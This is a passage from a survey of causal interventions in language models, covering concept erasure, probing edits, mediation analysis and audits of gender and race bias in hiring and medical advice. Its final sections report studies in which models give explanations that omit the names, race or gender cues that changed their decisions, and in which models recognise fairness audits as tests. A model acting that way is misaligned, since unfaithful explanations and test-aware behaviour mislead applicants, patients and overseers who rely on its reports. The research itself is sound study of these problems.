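x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still recover some of the information. LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and its largest effect in layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect in layer 6. This suggests that INLP's effect in the middle layers came largely from removing other information.

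Mean projection and LEACE can both remove information about features correlated with the one being erased. For example, if nouns are more formal on average, the two averages also differ in the second number, so making them equal removes some information about formality.

### Amnesic probing with the newer methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original tests on BERT. The table shows accuracy with the word hidden, starting from 56.98%. The first figure in each pair is for removing the property and the second is for removing the same number of random directions:

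| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 17.0% / 9.2% | 44.6% / 56.7% | 48.2% / 56.5% |
| Fine part of speech | 13.9% / 4.7% | 34.2% / 56.7% | 37.6% / 56.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 33.3% / 54.3% | 48.6% / 56.9% | 50.4% / 56.7% |

With the newer methods, removing random directions has almost no effect, so the drops in accuracy are much easier to interpret. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 points, compared with 52 in the original study. This is better evidence that BERT uses information tied to dependency labels, and it indicates that most of the original drop came from damage to other information. Attaching the correct labels also restored accuracy more fully than it did after INLP.

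INLP failed the random control for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, whether the word was hidden or visible. For fine parts of speech with the word visible, the original study had found a 44-point gap between INLP and the random control. In the repeat, INLP ran for 17 rounds instead of 13, and removing random directions did more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to chance differences in how INLP trains its probes.

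The failed controls are not strong evidence against INLP, however, because removing random directions eliminates more dimensions than removing the same number of INLP directions. In the test of dependency labels with the word visible, removing 779 INLP directions eliminated 629 of the data's 739 independent dimensions, whereas removing 779 random ones would eliminate them all. Accuracy in that control was 4.67%, the same as in the original test where nothing could have been left. A fairer control would eliminate as many dimensions as INLP did.

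Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each test. They could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so it is unknown whether these would still appear unimportant with a better method.

### Parts of speech in larger models

INLP does too much damage to apply to every layer at once. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to do this with parts of speech in two families of larger models. They measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, which is higher when predictions are worse:

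| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The random control supports this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An older erasure method called SAL did more harm, raising the figure for LLaMA 7B to 3.24. Using SAL alone would have overstated the importance of parts of speech, and LEACE may overstate it too. On Pythia's text, a model that used only word frequencies would need 2.66 bits. Pythia 12B did worse than that after the erasure, so it probably lost more than part-of-speech information.

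### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

These methods prevent only linear classifiers from detecting a property. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to vectors for words that lean male or female, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

BERT's layers are not linear, so they may be able to use what remains. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had recovered most of the information, so removing a property from an early layer may have little effect even if the model uses it. The problem is smaller in the last layer because little processing follows it.

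Removing non-linear information is harder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees that a concept is fully removed, and proposes a method with stronger guarantees. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested another method and found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remained, so thorough removal may again destroy other information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every classifier without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the property in encrypted form.

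Even the guarantee against linear classifiers depends on how one measures success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two groups have the same average representation, a linear score may still rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance.

### A task that requires the property

Predicting an arbitrary word may not require much grammar, so Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested BERT on subject-verb agreement. The correct verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. They hid the verb and used INLP to remove this information, called grammatical number, from BERT's representations.

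Removing grammatical number from the subject harmed BERT's choice of verb form only in the first 8 layers, while removing it from the masked verb's position caused harm only after layer 9. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the information moves from the subject to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, much of it through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they blocked only the verb's position from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they blocked every word from doing so.

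The study also has a better control than removing random directions. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, so the team could remove the verbs' number directions from the noun, and the nouns' number directions from the verb. Neither swap did much harm, so general damage from INLP is unlikely to explain the main result. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the model uses the erased information than the tests with dependency labels do.

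The erasure result does not show how BERT finds the subject. The sentences come from the Wikipedia collection by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, where the subject is often the noun nearest the verb, so a model that only copied that noun's number would also do worse after the erasure.

### How reliable is erasure?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used the same kind of sentence to test the methods themselves. They trained separate probes to check each edit. Completeness, C, measures how fully the edit changed the number of the subject. Selectivity, S, measures how well it preserved the number of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". Both range from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

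R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.46. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same probes but switches grammatical number between singular and plural instead of removing it. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.83. No method was reliable in every layer, and methods that removed a property did worse than those that switched it.

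Some of this gap may come from the test, which counts a removal as complete only if the checking probe gives singular and plural equal probability. The probe learned from ordinary sentences, and English has no form of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural. The probe's output for a representation without number may be a poor guide to what the representation still contains. BERT's training included no such representations either, so its mistakes after an erasure may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the property. Switching the number from singular to plural avoids this problem because "boys" is an ordinary word.

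*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied these measures to larger models, comparing a new method with AlterRep and two others on Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. The new method had perfect completeness and was more reliable than the others on all but one set of grammatical tests.

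## Changing grammar and gender information inside a model

Deleting a property from a model's internal representations can show only that the model's predictions get worse, which general damage can also cause. Altering the property is a stricter test, because we can also predict which way the output should move if the model uses that property. If a model chooses verbs by the number of the subject, changing its representation of the subject from singular to plural should make "are" more likely and "is" less likely. The opposite change should do the reverse, and random damage is unlikely to produce both results.

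### Moving a verb into a relative clause

To study relative clauses, Ravfogel and colleagues developed AlterRep, the method that did well at switching grammatical number in Canby's tests. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb belongs to the skater, so it should be "is". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause "the officers love" would match it to the officers and predict "are". The researchers edited BERT's representation of the blank so that it encoded a position either inside or outside the clause, and recorded the probabilities of "is" and "are".

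They first used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. For each direction w, scaled to length 1, a positive value of w·h means that a probe places the word with representation h inside a clause. The two edited versions are

inside: h₀ + α Σ |w·h| w

outside: h₀ − α Σ |w·h| w

Here h₀ is h with its components along the eight directions removed, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the previous section's two-number example, where the first number encoded the part of speech, an edit of this kind with α = 1 would turn the noun (3, 1) into (−3, 1), the representation of the verb. The team used α = 4, which would give (−12, 1).

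When the two nouns differed in number, BERT originally gave the wrong verb a probability of 8% on average. The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, most of all in layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points. This is within the margin of error, though there was little room for improvement. Among sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the drop reached 16 points. That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any disturbance could reduce errors in sentences chosen for their errors.

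The increase in errors is more convincing because general damage should also raise errors in sentences where both nouns have the same number, or where there is no relative clause, and the edits had no significant effect on those. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern either. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to encode these clauses in a partly general way. Probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as predicted.

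### Choosing between two readings

Some sentences have two possible structures. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", "was" fits if the sentence joins two statements, "the man saw the girl" and "the dog was tall". "Were" fits if "the girl and the dog" is a single phrase. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited BERT's representations to push them toward one structure or the other. Both readings are valid, so the edit only has to move the model from one to the other.

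They trained a probe p to predict how far apart two words are in the tree that represents a sentence's structure. Training a probe normally adjusts the probe to fit the representations. To make a counterfactual, the team kept the probe fixed and adjusted the representation z′ instead, in many small steps:

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(p(z′), s′)

Here s′ is the target structure, L is the probe's loss when s′ counts as correct, ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The representation changes until the probe predicts s′ from it.

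In most layers of pretrained BERT, edits toward the "were" structure made plural verbs more likely than edits toward the "was" structure did. In sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the method also shifted BERT's predictions between words like "she" and adverbs like "suddenly". But a second kind of probe, which predicts each word's depth in the syntax tree, had no consistent effect.

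The team then tested a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The answer depends on whether "with the telescope" describes the boy or how the girl saw him. The model's answer depended more on which layer the team changed than on which structure they chose. The team suggested that this model might not use the syntax that the probes detected, but said the experiment could not prove this.

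### Dropout probes and redundant information

A year later, Tucker and colleagues argued that such null results can be false negatives, because the probe and the later layers may use different copies of the same syntactic information. To look for duplication, they split each of BERT's 768-number representations in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain 4.8 nats, so most of the information in one half is also in the other.

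Their solution was to hide a random part of the representation from the probe during training, changing the part with each batch. The resulting "dropout probe" cannot depend on a single copy of the information. Suppose that a representation is (1, 1), where both numbers encode the same property. An ordinary probe might learn to use only the first number. Switching the property with that probe would produce (−1, 1), and the output of a model that uses the second number would not change. A dropout probe learns to use both numbers, so the edit produces (−1, −1).

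With dropout, even depth probes changed pretrained BERT's predictions in the expected direction. In a question-answering model, given questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits to layer 2 with ordinary probes shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2%. Edits with probes trained with half of their input hidden shifted them by about 20%. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting the structure, so better parsing does not explain the larger effect.

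However, the later study does not simply reverse the earlier one, because it used a smaller question-answering model and trained its probes for longer. The longer training alone increased the effect of an ordinary distance probe. The effects were also strongest for the new questions about who was tall, and smaller for the two types that the 2021 study had used, the telescope questions and sentences with relative clauses.

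Tucker and colleagues also used the probes to help the model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Giving the model the correct structure at layer 4 improved its answers to questions like this. On the sentences used to choose the settings, edits to that layer scored at best 75.8 F1 with dropout probes and 73.4 with ordinary ones. The improvement is evidence that the model can use syntax, but someone had to supply the correct structure for every sentence.

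### A model that passes HANS without a detectable use of syntax

Even with dropout probes, the team found no effect in two versions of BERT fine-tuned for NLI, one on MNLI alone and the other on MNLI plus HANS. The team tested them on ambiguous pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". Both models always answered that the second sentence follows from the first, whichever structure the team injected, and no edit shifted more than 1% of the probability.

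The MNLI model scored 50% on 486 pairs taken from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", because it answered "yes" to every pair. The model trained on HANS scored 99%. Injecting the correct structure did not significantly change either score. Tucker and colleagues conclude that adding HANS to the training data may not be enough to make a model use syntax. The model could instead have learned shortcuts that work for the HANS templates.

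That conclusion is plausible for the model trained on HANS, but the second test could hardly have shown otherwise, because a model that already scores 99% cannot improve much when given the correct structure. Injecting the wrong structure would be more informative, since a model that uses syntax should then make mistakes. The first test has a similar weakness if the models were almost certain of "yes", because even a considerable internal change may then barely affect their probabilities. The model might also use a form of syntax that neither kind of probe captures. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more direct experiment, which would swap the information about who did what to whom and then measure performance on HANS.

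### Tracing gender through GPT-2

Researchers can apply the same logic to social bias by changing gender information in one part of a model at a time. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave GPT-2 openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

y = P(he) / P(she)

For "nurse", these were 3.1% and 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When the team replaced "nurse" with "man", they became 31.5% and 2.4%, so y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

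total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find out how much of this effect passes through some component z, such as an attention head or a neuron (one of the numbers in a representation), they measured two more quantities:

direct effect = y("man", with z as it was for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with z as it would be for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

A mediator, z, is a component that passes on part of the effect of changing a word, much as a drug might affect a patient's health partly by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. The direct effect is what changing the word does when z stays the same, and the indirect effect is what changing z does when the word stays the same.

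In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons at the position of the job title was enough to reproduce the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings, the model's initial representations of words, or in the first layer. This is not very surprising, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as replacing the word. The neurons' individual effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one by one can miss most of an effect.

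The total effect in this test is a poor measure of social bias. If a model assigned "he" and "she" equal probability for a nurse, y would be 1, but changing "nurse" to "man" would still produce a total effect of 12.1. A model should respond to the word "man", so some of the neurons that pass on the effect may be working correctly.

A second test avoids this problem by using WinoBias sentences in which knowledge of the world, rather than grammar, shows who the pronoun refers to. For "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the team compared the probabilities of two continuations, "was caring", which suggests the nurse, and "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. They then changed "she" to "he". If a model has no gender stereotypes, the ratio of the two probabilities should stay the same, and the total effect should be zero.

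Copying the attention patterns of only 10 of the model's 144 heads reproduced the effect of copying all 144. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers, and one attended directly to the person who fit the stereotype. But some heads reduced the effect, which makes it easier for a few heads chosen for their strong effects to match the total.

Larger models generally showed stronger effects on WinoBias:

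| Model | Parameters | Selected sentences | All usable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 1.05 | 0.66 |

The team's main results use the selected sentences, which exclude those with negative effects and the weakest quarter of those with positive effects. This makes the average bias look larger, but the trend with model size is similar in both columns. The Qwen2.5 models showed the opposite trend, with a WinoBias gap that shrank with size. Those models were also trained to follow instructions and reasoned before answering, so the two trends do not necessarily conflict.

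### The same analysis for subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied this method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They replaced a singular subject with a plural one, such as "author" with "authors", and measured the change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. When the verb came immediately after its subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with the values below 250 that Vig and colleagues had found for job titles.

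For one pair of sentences, the total effect plus 1 equals the odds of the right verb with the singular subject multiplied by the odds with the plural subject. An effect of 1,000 therefore means that the right verb is typically about √1,001 ≈ 32 times as likely as the wrong one. So whether the subject is singular or plural strongly affects GPT-2's choice of verb, but GPT-2 may not be parsing the sentence, since copying the nearest noun's number would also work here.

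Putting a phrase or clause with another noun between the subject and verb reduced the effect, but adverbs increased it, so distance alone does not explain the reduction. The important neurons also changed. When the verb was next to the subject, the indirect effects of the strongest neurons grew toward the final layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms for agreement. XLNet, a model trained on many different word orders, showed only one pattern.

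GPT-2 also tended to use more of the same neurons for sentences with similar structures. This suggests some sensitivity to structure, although the team based the comparison on the layer that best matched their expectations. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently prefer the right verb more strongly, but spread the effect over more layers.

### When a search method finds an effect anywhere

To alter a property, researchers must first find where the model encodes it, and a powerful search can find something to alter even where the model has learned nothing. CausalGym, the set of 29 grammatical tasks by Arora and colleagues, compares methods for finding a single direction a that controls the output. In a typical task, one sentence begins "The author near the senators" and the other "The authors near the senators". The team moves the part of the representation along a from the second sentence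 into the first:

x′ = x + (x₂·a − x·a) a

If *a* encodes the subject's number, the model should now continue the first sentence with "are". The team measured the effect as the logarithm of the factor by which the edit changes the odds between the two verbs, so zero means no effect.

A probe finds a by separating the two kinds of sentence, without considering the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead tries to find the direction whose transfer makes the desired word most likely. It could therefore succeed by finding any way to control the output. To test for this, Arora and colleagues trained each method on a control task that replaced the correct words with "dog" and "give", which have no connection to the grammar. The last column subtracts the effect in the control task for Pythia 6.9B:

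| Method | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but most of it disappeared after the subtraction, and the simple probe then had a larger effect than DAS. DAS also found effects in an untrained model with random weights. A large effect from DAS is therefore weak evidence that a model uses grammar, unless a control shows that the same search fails when there is nothing to find.

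### Grammar in larger models

Activation patching is a simpler method that copies a component's entire output from one sentence to another, without searching for a direction. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used it in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* on Pythia and Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared openings such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", but the second still needs an object.

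In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads carried this information in seven different constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". The other models also had a shared mechanism. But the team found no common mechanism for words such as "any", which fits after "No student has liked" but not after "The student has liked". They suggest these words depend on a mix of grammar and meaning that varies between contexts.

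Strengthening three of the shared heads in Pythia 1B also improved its scores on sentences outside the original experiment, including BLiMP sentences with similar dependencies and sentences where a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb. It also improved performance on HANS, the inference task on which BERT had ignored grammar, which links that task to a component that handles grammar in word prediction. DAS did worse in this study too, because the directions it learned failed on sentences with new words and templates, while activation patching results stayed consistent.

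The mechanism developed faster for a common construction than for a rarer one. Questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" are about 15 times more common in one collection of English than constructions beginning "Who the dancer is listening to is". Information about the common construction was nearly at its final strength after 4,000 training steps, while information about the rarer one was still below its final level after 10,000. This supports the idea that models learn frequent patterns early, even complex ones.

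*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) similarly reports that large models use common units for different kinds of agreement, but Kumon and Yanaka point out that the paper does not directly test whether those units affect the output.

When a property is graded, researchers can predict how much the output should move as well as in which direction. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favor one pattern over the other. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied this preference in Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. They gave a model several sentences with the same verb and pattern, and averaged its representations at the next verb. Adding this average to the representation of a new sentence made the model more likely to repeat the pattern.

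The averages also encoded how strongly the original verb favored each pattern. The team could reverse a verb's preference for "to her" by changing it from b to 1 − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Verbs that had pushed the model most strongly toward "to her" then pushed it least. When the team set b to the same value for every verb, the differences between verbs nearly disappeared.

Another of their results shows why a successful edit can mislead. Language models usually repeat a pattern more readily when it was unexpected for the verb it appeared with. The averages encoded this mismatch between verb and pattern, and editing it changed the model's choices, but adding the unedited averages did not reproduce the stronger response to unexpected patterns. Editing information inside a model can therefore change its behavior even if the model does not normally use that information in the same way.

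### States that no real text produces

An edit can also change the output by putting the model into a state that real text never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce such states, which can be harmless or misleading. In the two-number example, a strong edit changed the noun to (−12, 1), while the real verb was (−3, 1). If later layers depend only on whether the first number is negative, the exaggeration makes no difference, but if some component responds only to values below −10, the edit triggers behavior that no real sentence would.

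Even a moderate edit can activate an unused part of a model. Imagine that the first number in a representation is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but later layers use only the second number, which is 0 for every real sentence. A search for a direction to edit might choose (1, 1), scaled to length 1. Replacing the singular representation's value along this direction with the plural one's changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though the model never uses the subject's grammatical number.

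Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed through a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes this dispute and tests ways of detecting misleading edits in cases where the right answer is known.

The objection that edits can create unnatural states is stronger against some studies of grammar and gender than others. AlterRep exaggerates the property it changes, but Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other edit strengths, and the edits did not affect the model's choice of verb in sentences where clause boundaries should not matter. Tucker and colleagues' gradient method can change a representation in any way that produces the desired probe output, and they suspect that unnatural states explain why some of their strongest edits made answers worse. Mediation analysis and activation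 patching copy values from real sentences, but they can still create unnatural combinations, such as a representation of "nurse" in which a few neurons have the values for "man". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites evidence that interactions between the original and copied values distort results more when those values are further apart, which is a reason to compare sentences that differ in only one word.

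## Social cues in hiring, medicine and other realistic decisions

Most of the evidence on gender and race so far comes from short, artificial sentences. Researchers run audits to find out whether these cues also affect decisions people might hand over to a model. They give a model the same job application or medical case several times, changing only a name, a pronoun or the manner of writing, and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to employers. The difference in interview rates between two sets of names is the causal effect of the name, as in the earlier example about names and sadness.

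### Realistic details bring bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a test that models usually passed. They added names suggesting a Black or White man or woman to real IT résumés and told the models not to discriminate, using one of four wordings. In four open models, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most 2 percentage points.

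The gaps grew when the prompt also gave the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B interviewed Black candidates 11 points more often than White ones. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates and women, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's language about diversity did not explain the gaps, which stayed about the same after the team deleted it.

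Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. This may be because a name can tip only close decisions, and each change to the prompt alters which decisions are close. Whatever the cause, passing an audit with one prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

Removing names may not help either. When the team replaced the names with membership in a college alumni network, models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

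### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also corrected the bias inside the open models. In each layer, they found a direction for race by comparing the average representations of texts about Black and White people, and did the same for gender. They then changed every representation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If texts about Black people average 6 along the direction and texts about White people average 2, the edit sets every text's value to 4. The erasure methods described earlier often set this value to 0, which may be far from both groups' averages. In early trials, setting it to 0 left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

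The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts but worked on real résumés. The edit also reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

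However, similar edits have failed elsewhere. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that recommend books and films, and reports that their recommendations under different gender conditions became less alike.

### Hiring audits that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level job postings. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table gives gaps in percentage points for five of the models, with positive numbers favoring White or male candidates:

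| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored White candidates by more than US employers did in a large experiment (1.6 points). Every later model either favored Black candidates or showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first reversed the gap and then removed it. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models predates 2024.

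The averages also hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black candidates by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the study, but it gave different answers to the two applications in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. It favored the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these and the White candidate in about 1,460. Most of these differences canceled out in the average, though each would have mattered to the applicant.

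Models can also favor men when estimating pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the descriptions also differed, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter and one of four acting as the expert.

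This may be consistent with the interview results. A model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what such a person earns, and men earn more on average. That would resemble the guesses about nurses and physicians in ambiguous sentences. The estimate would still do harm if an employer used it to make an offer.

Other audits also disagree. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which models scored women higher but Black men lower. It also cites a test with Indian names that found no significant effect of gender, caste or region.

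### A null result, and models that recognize the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a clear effect after a correction for the number of tests. Applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to count as a clear effect after that correction.

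The null result is fairly strong for hiring, where the data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the data don't rule out a penalty of that size for lending or triage. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each area and short prompts, and the models mostly answered without reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, so the same models might behave differently if the prompt included details about an employer.

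When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them equal. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed, so the equal rankings may not reflect fairness. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups in which the applicants' qualifications also varied, which the models identified as fairness tests only 2% of the time. In these groups, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race the study measured.

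### Patient messages

Medical audits have tested the effects of patients' writing style as well as their gender. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) excluded conditions that depend on sex, then edited more than 200 patient messages in nine ways. The edits changed or removed the patient's gender, made the language hesitant or dramatic, and added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the messages with advice. A smaller model then labelled whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

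Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the following figures exclude that variation. On average, editing the message changed the advice about managing at home in 7.3% of cases. Dramatic language had the largest effect, changing the advice in 12.9% of cases, but even extra spaces changed it in 6.4%. Under most edits, the models wrongly advised against seeing a clinician more often for women than for men.

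The team also reports that edits reduced the care recommended, but this measure counts only changes from more care to less, so it can rise when advice becomes less stable in both directions. For example, swapping gender raised the measure for all three kinds of advice, even though the swap turned men into women as well as women into men. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction.

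Dramatic language could also be a legitimate reason to change the advice if a clinician can learn something about the patient from it. A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the language was dramatic. Qwen2.5 32B's fell by 15.9 points. Tone affected these two models and Llama 3.3 70B more than gender did. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, so the main worry here was too much care.

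The team then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the edit. Across gender and tone edits, the models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This selection partly explains the physicians' stability. The models' losses are more informative, because the models changed their advice in cases where the physicians' majority view did not change.

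### Explanations that leave out the cue

A model's explanation can leave out what affected its decision, as GPT-3.5's did when it chose between the two nursing candidates, so readers can't rely on explanations instead of an audit to find these biases. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) demonstrated this problem. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading hints to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

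Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three models that had shown bias in hiring and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged either. They suggest that a model needs written steps to solve a hard problem, but can judge a résumé without them and then produce a plausible justification.

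Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that models rarely mention when making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model proposes features that might matter, and another writes pairs of applications that differ in them. The method flags a feature if it changes decisions but the tested model mentions it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Across seven models, all the gender effects it flagged favored women and all the racial effects favored minorities. It also found cues that nobody had specified in advance, such as formal tone, which raised loan approval rates by 3 to 4 percentage points in two Gemma 3 models.

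Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its explanation was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other, and its explanation was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation sounds reasonable by itself, and a loan officer would see only one of them.

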